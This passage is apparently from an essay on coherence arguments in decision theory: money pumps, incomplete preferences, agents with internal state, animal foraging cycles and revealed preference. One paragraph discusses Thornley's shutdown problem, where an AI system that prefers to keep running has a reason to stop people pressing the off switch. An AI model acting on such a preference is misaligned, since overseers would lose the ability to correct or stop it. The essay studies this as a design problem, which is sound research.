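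Richard Ngo develops the point in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) by asking what we should count as an outcome. An agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states of the world at a single time, and being back in San Francisco is the same outcome as being there at the start, the agent has paid $150 for nothing. If outcomes are trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states, the agent may like going round in a circle.

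We might try to avoid this by insisting that a sensible agent only cares about states, but that would exclude two goals Ngo describes. An author might want at least one person to read their book every year for the next thousand years. A musician might want to play a great song all the way through, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. In both cases, the state of the world at the end doesn't determine whether the person succeeded, since records and memories can be wrong.

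Ngo argues that even if the traveller's preferences are over states, we can't show that they are incoherent, because nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller is a little older, may be sunburnt, and remembers the journey. If any of these differences can matter, "San Francisco after the trip" is a new outcome, and the three journeys don't form a cycle. We usually ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we would normally call their preferences inconsistent, although by then they also remember refusing. But no axiom specifies which details an agent may care about.

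Ngo concludes that formal coherence isn't a good way to predict real-world behaviour, and prefers to use "goal-directedness", which he acknowledges is subjective. In a note added later, he says he is no longer confident in the two definitions he used but still stands by the essay's general argument.

### Telling outcomes apart

We could reply that some differences between outcomes shouldn't count. John Broome, whose rule Gustafsson discusses, proposes that we treat two outcomes as different if and only if it is rationally permissible to prefer one to the other.

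For example, someone might prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to going mountaineering, but prefer going mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle only if staying at home is the same outcome in both comparisons. The person might think that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome. If it is reasonable to care about being a coward, then under Broome's rule "staying at home" is two different outcomes and there is no cycle. If two cups of coffee differ only in which of two identical machines made them, it would presumably be unreasonable to prefer one, so the rule treats them as the same outcome.

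Gustafsson changes Broome's rule slightly, treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires us to be indifferent between them. The two rules differ when rationality requires a preferential gap. If two outcomes were so unlike each other that no reasonable person could rank them, Broome's rule would count them as the same, because preferring either would be impermissible, while Gustafsson's would count them as different.

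Under either rule, whether Ngo's traveller has lost anything depends on what it is reasonable to want. Liking a drive around the bay seems reasonable, so a traveller who enjoys the ride hasn't wasted $150, but one who only wants to be in the best city has.

The rule also affects the candidate whom the dean exploits. The candidate could object to ending up with contract A and $1 less only when they could have kept A for free. If this counts as a separate outcome, they can refuse the first offer of the Upfront Money Pump. Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about this for its own sake. Given their preferences, the candidate wouldn't have kept A anyway, so Gustafsson treats the lost opportunity as a sunk cost.

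He acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory, which doesn't restrict what people can want. This is a serious problem for coherence arguments. They were supposed to criticise an agent by its own standards, without judging its goals, but now they depend on a view about which goals are reasonable. A philosopher asking what rationality requires may find this acceptable. It is harder to accept in a prediction, because an agent can care about a detail whether or not that is reasonable.

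### Restoring some content

Grace argues, against Shah, that coherence arguments do imply a *force* towards goal-directed behaviour, even if every behaviour maximises some utility function. Shah's argument is about which behaviours are logically possible for a coherent agent, whereas a force is about how an agent tends to change. The twitching creature is coherent if it values twitching. But if it wants food and keeps spending its energy on movements that bring it none, both the creature and anyone designing a better version of it have a reason to change that behaviour.

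A different reply is to say in advance what the agent cares about. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, considers an agent that moves from state to state and values only the state it ends in, so time or fuel matters only if using it changes the final state. Each action has one definite result.

Suppose a robot can move from any of three rooms to any other or stay where it is, and its policy is always to stay. If this policy is optimal, room 1 must be at least as valuable as room 2, because the robot stays in room 1 on its last move when it could have gone to room 2. By the same reasoning, room 2 must be at least as valuable as room 1, because the robot also stays in room 2 if it starts there. The same is true of every pair of rooms, so the policy is optimal only if all three rooms are equally valuable, in which case every policy is optimal.

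Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to all policies in their setting. A policy reveals an inconsistent preference between two final states if both are available from more than one starting point and the policy sometimes leads to one and sometimes to the other. The policy can then be optimal only if those two states have equal value. If a chain of such ties connects all the final states, the policy is optimal only for an agent that values them all equally. Otherwise, it is optimal for some set of values that are not all equal.

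In the robot example, the theorem rules out only six of the 27 possible policies for the last move. A policy picks a destination for each of the three starting rooms, which gives $3^3 = 27$ policies, and the theorem excludes those that use every room as a destination. It allows, for example, a policy where the robot stays in rooms 1 and 3 but moves from room 2 to room 1, because the robot could be an agent that values rooms 1 and 3 equally and room 2 less.

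Still, this is enough to answer Shah's argument in this setting, because here some behaviour doesn't maximise any non-trivial utility function. It also answers the objection that nobody will offer us a money pump, since the robot loses out without trading with anyone. Wentworth and Lorell agree with Shah that if we could also assign rewards to earlier steps, any policy would be optimal for some set of rewards. For example, we could reward the robot for staying put. *Coherence of caches and agents*, a companion post by Wentworth, makes the same point about the value an agent assigns to each state, which is largely arbitrary if short-term rewards can be anything, but not if only long-term results count.

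Wentworth and Lorell expect the importance of distant goals to carry over to more realistic settings, but they say the proof breaks down completely if the agent is uncertain about its current state (here, the robot's location). An apparently pointless move might then help the agent gather or store information.

A commenter on *A simple toy coherence theorem* raises the more basic objection that, if the theorem only applies to agents that value certain things, we need an argument that a superintelligent AI would be one of them. One possible argument is that developers often reward a system for getting the right final answer, however it gets there, which might lead it to care mainly about final results. But that is a claim about training, and a system could also learn to value some of the steps along the way.

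## Incomplete preferences and agents with internal state

Gustafsson's case for expected utility depends on completeness, so it matters whether a capable agent could have preferential gaps. For example, a tenant who scores flats for space and location might have such a gap.

| Flat | Space | Location |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, a large flat on the edge of town | 3 | 1 |
| A−, the same flat without its spare room | 2 | 1 |
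| B, a small flat in the centre | 1 | 3 |

The tenant prefers one flat to another if the first scores at least as high on both counts and higher on at least one. They therefore prefer A to A−, but have no preference between A and B or between A− and B.

This is a gap rather than indifference. If the tenant had been indifferent between A− and B, adding the spare room would have settled the choice, just as the free books would have for an indifferent donor.

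An observer can easily miss a gap in the tenant's preferences, because the tenant has to live somewhere and will pick a flat anyway. The same problem can arise in training AI systems, because developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to a system learning from their choices, since they may choose differently the next time.

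Statisticians can sometimes detect gaps in people's preferences without tracking individuals. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility, which allows some options to be incomparable. They show that an instrumental variable (roughly, an outside influence on choices that is unrelated to tastes) can give grounds to reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. They apply their methods to data from the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

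### Several utility functions instead of one

Robert Aumann studied utility without completeness in 1962 and called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms (quoted in Duarte (2026), *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*). He showed that under suitable conditions there is still a utility function that gives a preferred lottery a higher expected utility. The tenant could use the sum of the two scores, which is 4 for A, 3 for A− and 4 for B. But this sum also ranks B above A−, a preference the tenant doesn't have.

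To recover the tenant's ranking exactly, we need to keep both scores and treat each as a utility function. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a general version of this. If preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set $U$ of utility functions such that

$$L \succeq M \iff EU_u(L) \geq EU_u(M) \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U$$

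The agent is indifferent between two lotteries when every utility function in its set gives them the same expected utility, and has a preferential gap when the functions disagree about which is better.

This representation also covers gambles on the flats. A coin flip between A and B averages 2 for both space and location, so the tenant prefers it to A−, even though they don't prefer B to A−. They have a gap between the coin flip and A, and between the coin flip and B.

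The set of functions isn't unique. We could add the average of the two scores as a third utility function without changing the ranking, because whenever both scores favour an option, so does their average. We therefore can't infer how many separate desires the agent has from the number of functions.

When the probabilities aren't given, an agent's beliefs can be incomplete as well as its desires. Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, drops completeness from a framework related to Savage's and obtains a set of expected utilities in which the value of a prize may depend on the state, as the value of lemonade depends on the weather. At least one member of the set must be an ordinary pair of a probability function and a utility function. To make every member such a pair, Nau must strengthen the axiom about states. Duarte finds a similar difficulty when the outcomes are quantum measurement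 effects. The agent's overall ranking can treat all states alike even if some of the individual utility functions don't.

### From A to B, and from B to A−

The simplest money pump for completeness comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose the tenant lives in A and knows that a letting agency will offer to swap A for B and, if they accept, will then offer to swap B for A−. The tenant has no preference against either swap. If they accept both, they end up in their old flat without the spare room.

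But they could stay in A, or move to B and stay there, without going against any of their preferences. The candidate with cyclic preferences over contracts was in a worse position, because those preferences required every step towards the loss.

To remove even the risk of this loss, Thornley proposes that agents never choose an option they consider worse than one they have already turned down. The tenant turns down A by moving to B. A− is worse than A, so they refuse the second swap and stay in B.

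This policy would be a poor defence if it made the agent act against its own preferences. Thornley proves that it never does, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and that it can work out what it would choose later and take that into account now.

Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. For the tenant, X is A, Y is A− and Z is B. The policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X, so the agent must choose Z. This goes against its preferences only if Z is worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X. Everything the agent could get by turning down X would be worse than X, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken X. The same reasoning works with more than two remaining options.

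The assumption about knowing the trades matters. Suppose the tenant moves from A to B, and the building in the centre then burns down. The only flats left are A− and one that scores 1 on both counts. Both are worse than A, so the policy forbids both, and the tenant has nowhere to live. Thornley blames the loss in such cases on the agent's ignorance, not its preferences. That is reasonable, but an agent in the real world would need a version of the policy that allows for bad luck.

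Gustafsson tries to turn Chang's example into a pump that does force a loss. By decision-tree separability, A can't make choosing A− over B irrational once A is no longer available. But he considers the two swaps together irrational, and thinks an irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice, so the first swap must be irrational. If this is right, rationality requires the tenant to keep A whenever the alternative is a later choice between A− and B, and Gustafsson uses this requirement to build the pump.

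Thornley replies that a prediction about AI needs a different premise, namely that advanced agents' choices *won't* depend on options they have already passed up. This premise is false if any advanced agent follows his policy, and agents with gaps in their preferences have a good reason to follow it.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, generalizes the idea into a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent looks at the plans its preferences currently allow and picks one that no other plan beat at an earlier stage. The rule excludes moving to B and then to A− because that plan was worse from the start than staying in A.

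Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. The proof needs only a weaker condition than transitivity, that no chain of "at least as preferred" judgements leads back to its start if one of the preferences in it is strict. For an agent that simply picks an acceptable plan at each point, the proof also assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that applies the rule by reasoning backwards from its final choices doesn't need this assumption.

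### Choices that depend on history

A tenant who follows Thornley's policy may choose A− over B if those are the first two flats they see, but not if they have already turned down A. So their choice depends on which flats they remember turning down, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not take into account.

John Wentworth had already considered agents of this kind in 2019. He interpreted a gap in an agent's preferences as a tendency to stay put, so an agent that prefers neither of two options keeps whichever it has. Its current position then works as an internal state that affects what it does next.

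Wentworth showed that such an agent behaves like several parties who must all consent to a change. Suppose Sam and Lena share a flat. Sam cares only about space and Lena only about location, and either can veto a move. If they live in A−, they will accept A, because Sam gains and Lena loses nothing. But Sam will veto a move from A to B, and Lena will veto a move from B to A. The couple will therefore stay in A or B depending on where they started, which no single utility function over the flats explains.

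The couple will never pay to end up back where they started, because every move they accept leaves at least one of them better off and neither worse off. More generally, a committee of this kind can reproduce any ranking of finitely many options that has no cycles. The committee as a whole may not have a utility function, even though each member has an ordinary one.

Wentworth's main example was a financial market. What a market buys and sells depends on which traders are rich, which depends on earlier trades. The traders don't jointly choose between distributions of wealth, so the market has no preference between them. Wentworth suggested that people might also be better described as committees than as single maximisers, because their behaviour often depends on how they reached their current situation.

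This gives an observer another way to describe an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent contains separate parties, because one tenant with two scores and a habit of staying put would behave exactly like Sam and Lena.

### Contracting towards completeness

Staying put can mean missing a free improvement, which Wentworth's original argument did not account for. Suppose Sam and Lena live in A−, and the agency offers to swap it for B and then to swap B for A. Accepting both offers would get them the spare room for free. But Sam vetoes the move to B, so they stay in A−.

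*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) concludes from cases like this that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies, because the parties can do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. In the essay, two friends who disagree about pizza toppings agree to give up some of their vetoes, and the same kind of contract works for the flats. Wentworth credits the argument to Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher.

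Suppose the couple is equally likely to start in A− or B, and expects the agency to offer to swap A− for B and then B for A. Sam agrees not to veto the move to B. Lena agrees to toss a coin and, if it lands heads, to give up her veto on the move to A. After the first offer they are certain to be in B, and they then move to A half the time.

| Arrangement | Chance of A− | Chance of B | Chance of A | Average space | Average location |
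| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| They sign the contract | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |

The contract replaces A− with A, and the coin keeps the chance of B the same in both rows. If Lena gave up her veto completely, they would always end up in A, and her average score would fall from 2 to 1.

According to Wentworth and Lorell, a contract like this is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. They also show that if an agent never has this pattern of preferences, a utility function can describe its ranking. They conclude that agents have an incentive to keep contracting, or modifying themselves, until their preferences are complete.

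Whether the contract is really an improvement depends on how we compare gambles. It improves the couple's chances, but on a particular occasion it may put them in B when they would otherwise have stayed in A−, and they don't prefer B to A−. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss this problem, which philosophers call opaque sweetening. Here is a version with the same three flats and a fair coin:

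| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | A | B |
| Second | B | A− |

Both gambles give a half chance of B. The first also gives a half chance of A, while the second gives a half chance of A−, which is worse than A. A principle called Stochastic Dominance therefore requires the agent to prefer the first gamble. But whichever way the coin lands, the flat the agent gets from the second gamble is not worse than the one they would have got from the first, so a rival principle, Statewise Maximality, permits the agent not to prefer the first.

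Francis and Gustafsson argue for Stochastic Dominance. They reject one argument that appeals to what the agent would think with full information and another that assumes final outcomes take priority. The representation by several utility functions supports their conclusion, since the first gamble averages 2 for both space and location, while the second averages 1.5 for space and 2 for location. So the contract offers a real gain over keeping both vetoes.

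The gain doesn't require completeness, however. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley points out that the couple loses out only because they consider each swap separately. He suggests a rule called Caprice, under which an agent doesn't make a series of trades if another available series would end in something better, and chooses arbitrarily among those that remain. If the couple starts in A−, they can see that two swaps will take them to A, so they won't stay there. If they start in B, they may stay. They can therefore end up with a half chance each of A and B, as they would under the contract, while still having no preference between the two.

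Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a related oddity in their model, in which the parties look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They suggest this could still be realistic if a designer, evolution or a training process sets a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance. Thornley accepts this possibility, but notes that a human designer could also decide to leave the gaps in the agent's preferences. Wentworth and Lorell's argument also assumes that the parties agree about which offers are likely and that their negotiations don't break down.

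### When the trades are uncertain

Wentworth replies to the Caprice rule that a real agent rarely knows which trades it will be offered. The rule can allow for this by comparing lotteries. Suppose the couple lives in A−, and there is only a one in four chance that the agency will offer A after they move to B. If they would accept that offer, moving gives average scores of 1.5 for space and 2.5 for location. Staying gives 2 and 1, which is better for space but worse for location, so they have a gap and may do either. If the chance were three in four, moving would give 2.5 and 1.5, which is better than staying on both scores, so they would have to move.

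Another commenter objects that staying in A− is a mistake even when the chance is only one in four. If the couple moves, they will end up either in A, which is better than A−, or in B, which isn't worse. Thornley replies that judging options in this way leads to cycles. The three flats are enough to show this, if exactly one of three events will happen:

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
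| First | A | A− | B |
| Second | A− | B | A |
| Third | B | A | A− |

The first gamble has a better result than the second in event 1, and the couple has no preference between the two gambles' results in the other two events. The commenter's standard therefore requires the couple to prefer the first gamble to the second. For the same reason, it requires them to prefer the second to the third, and the third to the first. These preferences form a cycle, so the standard is too strong.

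There is a better reason to think that planning ahead removes gaps from an agent's behaviour. Suppose a coin will decide whether the tenant has to choose between A− and B or between A and B. The tenant could plan to take A− in the first case and B in the second, which gives average scores of 1.5 and 2. But taking B in the first case and A in the second gives 2 and 2. A tenant who plans for both cases together will therefore reject the first plan, and so won't choose A− over B and B over A, the pattern that would have shown an observer that the tenant has a gap.

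If the agent can also choose between plans at random, any plan that no other plan beats on both scores maximizes some weighted average of the scores, by the same reasoning as in the complete class theorem. The agent's behaviour under that plan fits a single utility function, although its preferences don't determine the weights.

In a discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth makes a similar objection to Petersen's rule. He thinks an agent using the rule picks a plan at the beginning and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that choosing a plan doesn't mean preferring it to the alternatives. If a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare hay with water, we can predict where it will end up once it starts walking towards the hay, but it might go to the water next time. Petersen also proves a limit on how far the rule can complete an agent's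 preferences when the agent meets options it had never considered.

These positions are compatible. A single plan can look like a utility maximiser's, and the gap can still show up across decisions that the agent didn't plan together. How often we would see the gap depends on how far ahead the agent plans.

### Would artificial agents avoid exploitation?

Thornley's interest in gaps comes from the problem of designing a useful AI system that people can shut down. A system that prefers to keep running has a reason to stop people pressing the off switch, and one that prefers to be shut down has a reason to get them to press it. If a system were indifferent, a small change in the benefits of either outcome could give it one of these preferences. Thornley hopes a system with a preferential gap would be more robust. For this to work, the system has to keep the gap through training and when it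 makes plans.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the wider argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and must therefore maximise expected utility. Like Gustafsson, he finds no true exploitation argument for continuity, so avoiding exploitation wouldn't guarantee that a system maximises expected utility. He also thinks the usual argument that AI systems will avoid exploitation is too quick. In that argument, developers will work hard to make the systems capable and discard the ones that perform badly.

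In one of his examples, an AI system designed to promote wellbeing treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would accept a fixed loss to avoid any chance of such suffering, however small. A swindler might try to exploit this by promising the system infinite value in return for £100, but the system could reasonably conclude that the swindler is probably lying and that there are better ways to spend the money. Violating an axiom may therefore give an adversary no practical way to profit, in which case developers are under less pressure to remove the violation.

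Bales suggests that we keep using formal models of advanced AI, but use several, including some without the continuity or completeness axioms, although we may be able to predict less about a system's behavior from models with fewer axioms. In some cases, he thinks it will be more useful to work out what goals a system is likely to develop, if any, than to find the right formal model of how it makes decisions.

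## Why hypothetical choices take an agent out of its environment

Whichever axioms we keep, we learn an agent's preferences in the same way. We imagine offering it two options, ask which it would take, and repeat the question with other pairs until we have a ranking. The agent will never meet most of these pairs. One objection to representation theorems is that this procedure takes the agent out of the environment in which it actually chooses. The objection combines four claims:

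1. The theorems need answers to choices that the agent's environment never poses.
2. An offer is evidence about the environment, so making the offer can change which option is best.
3. Somebody outside the agent supplies the menu, the probabilities and the outcomes, and the agent's body, memory and computation appear in none of them.
4. The ranking belongs to one moment, but an agent acts over time.

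Some of these claims could be right even if others are wrong. The claim about evidence is the easiest to check, and the argument about choices that never arise depends on it.

### An offer is also evidence

The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, imagines a distant acquaintance inviting someone to tea. The guest stays if the choice is between having tea and going away, but goes away if the acquaintance also offers cocaine. The guest doesn't want cocaine, but the offer makes having tea there unattractive.

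Suppose 1 in 100 acquaintances is dangerous, and half of the dangerous ones and 1 in 1,000 of the others offer cocaine with the tea. Out of 100,000 acquaintances, 500 dangerous ones and 99 harmless ones will offer cocaine, so a guest who is offered it should think there is an 83% chance that the host is dangerous. Let tea with a harmless host be worth 1, tea with a dangerous host −10, and leaving 0. Staying is then worth about 0.9 when the host offers only tea, and about −8 when the host also offers cocaine.

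The guest has the same values in both cases. But no single ranking of tea, cocaine and leaving fits both choices, because the order of tea and leaving in a ranking doesn't depend on what else is on offer.

A menu can also change what someone chooses without telling them anything new. Another of Sen's examples is a polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. With two slices on the plate, the guest takes the smaller. If the host adds a third slice that is bigger than both, the guest takes the one they had just declined, because it is no longer the greedy choice. Sen argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

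A defender of the theorems can reply that tea with a harmless host and tea with a dangerous host are different outcomes. In a Savage model, the host's character would be part of the state and the offer of cocaine would be evidence about it, which removes the inconsistency. But to build the model, we have to know what the guest takes the offer to mean, and that is one of the beliefs we hoped to infer from the guest's choices.

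### Cycles that selection favours

*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) shows that evolution can favour cyclic preferences, even though an animal with such preferences seems bound to waste food. In the paper's models, an animal that gains food at the highest possible rate can violate transitivity, because the options it has now indicate what food will be available later.

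The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* explains the result with an orange, a banana and an apple, which take different times to handle. The invented numbers below show how a cycle can arise. The wait is the time between finishing one fruit and finding the next.

| Fruit | Energy | Handling time | Energy per minute with a 1-minute wait | Energy per minute with an 11-minute wait |
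| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | 4 | 1 minute | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| Banana | 6 | 4 minutes | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| Orange | 10 | 9 minutes | 1.0 | 0.50 |

Where food is plentiful, the animal should eat apples, because in the time it takes to eat an orange it could find and eat several apples. Where food is scarce, it should eat the biggest fruit it can get. Suppose that apples and oranges grow together only where food is plentiful, while bananas grow alongside apples or oranges only where it is scarce. The best policy is then to take the orange over the banana, the banana over the apple, and the apple over the orange. An animal that always followed one fixed order would eat less well in at least one of these places.

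McNamara and colleagues also found that an option the animal doesn't choose can affect its choice between the others. The University of Bristol compares this to a property developer who renovates one house at a time and will retire in eight months. House A takes three months and earns £20,000, and house B takes eight months and earns £40,000. If nothing else will be for sale, the developer should buy B. But if house C, which takes five months and earns £30,000, will come on the market in three months, the developer should buy A now and C afterwards.

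*Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) presents an earlier model, in which an animal has to survive the winter, balancing its energy reserves against the danger from predators. An option it doesn't choose today still matters, because the animal can fall back on it after a run of bad luck.

A much smaller example can produce a cycle in the same way. A bird will starve unless it finds food within the next two days. The same two feeding sites will be open on both days, and once the bird has eaten, it can hide in safety.

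| Site | Chance that a predator kills the bird | Chance of food if the bird survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rich | 10% | 100% |
| Middling | 8% | 50% |
| Safe | 0% | 30% |

If the bird is still hungry on the second day, it should go to whichever site gives it the best chance of survival. Its chance is 90% at the rich site, 46% at the middling site and 30% at the safe site. We can use these chances to work out where it should start.

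| Sites open | Chance of survival if it starts at the first | Chance of survival if it starts at the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rich and middling | 90% | 87% |
| Middling and safe | 67% | 62% |
| Safe and rich | 93% | 90% |

The bird should choose the rich site over the middling one, the middling site over the safe one, and the safe site over the rich one. When it can fall back on the rich site, it should try the safe site first, which gives it a survival chance of $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.93$. When it can fall back only on the middling site, starting at the safe site gives it a chance of $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.46 \approx 0.62$, and it should start at the middling site instead. In at least one of the three situations, a bird with transitive preferences among the sites would be more likely to die.

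The bird loses nothing from this cycle, because each pair of sites comes with a different future. Someone could exploit the bird only by breaking the connection between a pair and its future, for example by showing the bird two sites and then closing one overnight.

The economist Herbert Gintis wasn't surprised by the 2014 results. In BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational*, he says the choices only seem to violate the axioms, because there are really more than three options. The bird example supports him, since the bird is choosing a plan, such as "the safe site today, and the rich site tomorrow if I'm still hungry". With three sites and two days there are nine plans, and their chances of survival range from 93% for that plan to 51% for the safe site on both days. Ranking the plans by these numbers can't produce a cycle, so the bird maximises expected utility, with survival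 as the utility.

Gintis's reply rescues the theorem, but an observer who uses that reply needs to know a lot about the environment. To list the nine plans, we had to know how long the sites would stay open, when the bird would starve, and what it could do after eating. A record of which site the bird picks from each pair doesn't include any of this information.

### Choices in the laboratory

An animal that evolved in one environment may keep choosing as if it were still there. In *Irrational choice and the value of information* (2015), Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik gave starlings a choice between options that led to food with different probabilities after a delay, and varied whether the birds learned the result in advance. The birds couldn't use this information, but they preferred an option with a lower chance of food if an early signal showed whether food was coming. The preference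 was strong when the signal came just after the choice, and didn't appear when it came just before the outcome.

Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that this preference would benefit the birds if they could use the information, as a predator does when it gives up chasing prey that is sure to escape. Suppose a bird takes one minute to find an insect and ten minutes to chase it. The bird catches one kind of insect half the time but doesn't find out whether it will until the chase is over. It catches another kind only a fifth of the time but knows at once whether it will.

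| Kind of insect | Time per insect caught if the bird can give up | Time per insect caught if it can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% chance, result known at the end | 22 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 20% chance, result known at once | 15 minutes | 55 minutes |

A bird that could give up hopeless chases would do better to prefer the insects that usually escape. In a laboratory that makes it wait ten minutes every time, the same preference loses it more than half its food. Houston, McNamara and Steer's *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (2007) explains why we should expect failures like this. Several rules of behaviour may do equally well where an animal evolved, but some of them may do very badly in a new environment such as the laboratory.

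Some cycles may have no hidden purpose, however. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019) reports an experiment in which worms chose between smells. At certain doses, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers ruled out the possibility that each worm had transitive preferences and only the group average was cyclic. They traced the behaviour to interactions inside single sensory neurons, which explains how the cycle arises but doesn't show that it helps the worm.

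Cycles also seem to be uncommon. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025) reports that analyses of several human and animal datasets found relatively few violations of transitivity, so a ranking is often a good summary of what an animal does in a test. The foraging models show only that selection doesn't always favour ranking the options an experimenter happens to offer.

### Choices that nobody offers

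The theorems also depend on how an agent would make choices that nobody will ever offer it. What makes it true that the agent would choose one way rather than the other?

An agent can have a disposition to choose a certain way even if it never faces the choice, just as a sugar lump that never gets wet is still soluble because of what it is made of. The structure of a brain or a program could determine what it would do if someone offered it the choice. We can test whether sugar is soluble by putting it in water and leaving everything else alone, but it is much harder to say what the test would be for a choice.

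In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher Edward Elliott (2021) considers an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes and wants. Ramsey's and Savage's theorems can help only if the interpreter first finds out Karl's preferences, and the usual method is to ask what Karl would choose if he had different options.

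Suppose Karl is deciding between Thai and Italian food. He has many other options, such as dancing like a chicken or singing a Springsteen ballad. Say there are 100 in total, with dancing ranked 83rd and singing 84th. On the usual method, Karl prefers dancing to singing if he would dance when these were his only two options.

If Karl's beliefs stayed the same in that situation, he would set off for the Thai restaurant as before. To behave differently, he would have to learn that he could only dance or sing, which would astonish him. He might conclude that he was dreaming, or that a gunman had taken him hostage and was forcing him to do one or the other. His choice would then depend on what he thought was happening, and we might learn nothing from it about his preferences today.

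If Karl learned only that he was *going to* dance or sing, his choice would show which he preferred. But he would learn that he *couldn't do anything else*, and so would have to revise his whole picture of how the world works. Elliott accepts that the method works for small changes to someone's options. If the restaurant runs out of green curry, what Karl orders instead is a good guide to his second choice.

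The physical facts do include what Karl would do if his *evidence* were different. The philosopher David Lewis thought an interpreter could use this kind of information, but Elliott argues that it doesn't determine Karl's preferences either. Evidence consists of sights, sounds and other sensations, and no sequence of these would tell Karl only that he was going to dance or sing.

Lewis had already argued that many sets of beliefs and desires would fit Karl's evidence and behaviour equally well. Suppose three possible worlds would look the same to Karl throughout his life, and he would do the same things in each. Elliott gives two interpretations of him:

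| World | Probability on the first interpretation | Value | Probability on the second interpretation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

Under both interpretations, the three worlds have a total probability of 0.6 and an average value of 7. Nothing Karl sees or does can distinguish the worlds, so both interpretations predict the same behaviour for the rest of his life. But under the first interpretation he thinks world 3 is the most likely of the three, and under the second he is certain it isn't the real one. Lewis concluded that an interpreter must also prefer beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who had lived Karl's life.

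### Is this any worse than ordinary measurement?

Physicists often reason about tests that they can't carry out, such as sliding a block across a frictionless surface or measuring a liquid's temperature with a thermometer that doesn't change it. We could treat a choice between two options, with beliefs held fixed, as the same kind of idealisation.

This is a good reply when we can estimate the disturbance. We can use smaller and smaller thermometers and check that the readings converge. An experimenter can offer the same choice in several ways, or draw the menu at random and tell the participant so. If the answers agree, the participant probably isn't learning much from the menu. But no series of less and less disruptive offers would leave Karl able only to dance or sing without changing his view of the world.

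Savage can avoid much of the difficulty because he meant his theory for small, isolated problems. The cook with the sixth egg has three obvious acts, and removing one of them would require only a small change to the kitchen. The objection is stronger against those who use the theorems to describe everything an agent believes and wants.

Economists who identify preferences with choices have a narrower defence. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues that they need to consider an agent's beliefs only when describing its options, and can still interpret preference as behaviour. Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, argues that the recent philosophical defences of revealed preference all fail. Even if Thoma is right, her defence doesn't help Elliott's interpreter, who has only physical facts and would need to know Karl's beliefs before describing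 his options.

Researchers can ask language models as many hypothetical questions as they like. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in text, from a set of 500, and fitted a utility to each outcome. The fit was better for larger models, and fewer than 1% of the largest models' preferences formed cycles. The results implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), criticise this kind of survey because models' answers can change with the format of the question, and because a preference that appears when a model has to pick a side may disappear when it can give a neutral answer. Even consistent answers would only show how a model is disposed to answer questions. Its choices don't bring about the outcomes,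 and it may respond to a question about trading lives as it would to a philosophy exercise or a test.

### The agent's body and memory

In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an outsider supplies the menu, the probabilities and the outcomes. Savage and Jeffrey don't take the probabilities as given, but even in their theories someone other than the agent has to decide which physical movements count as choosing which option.

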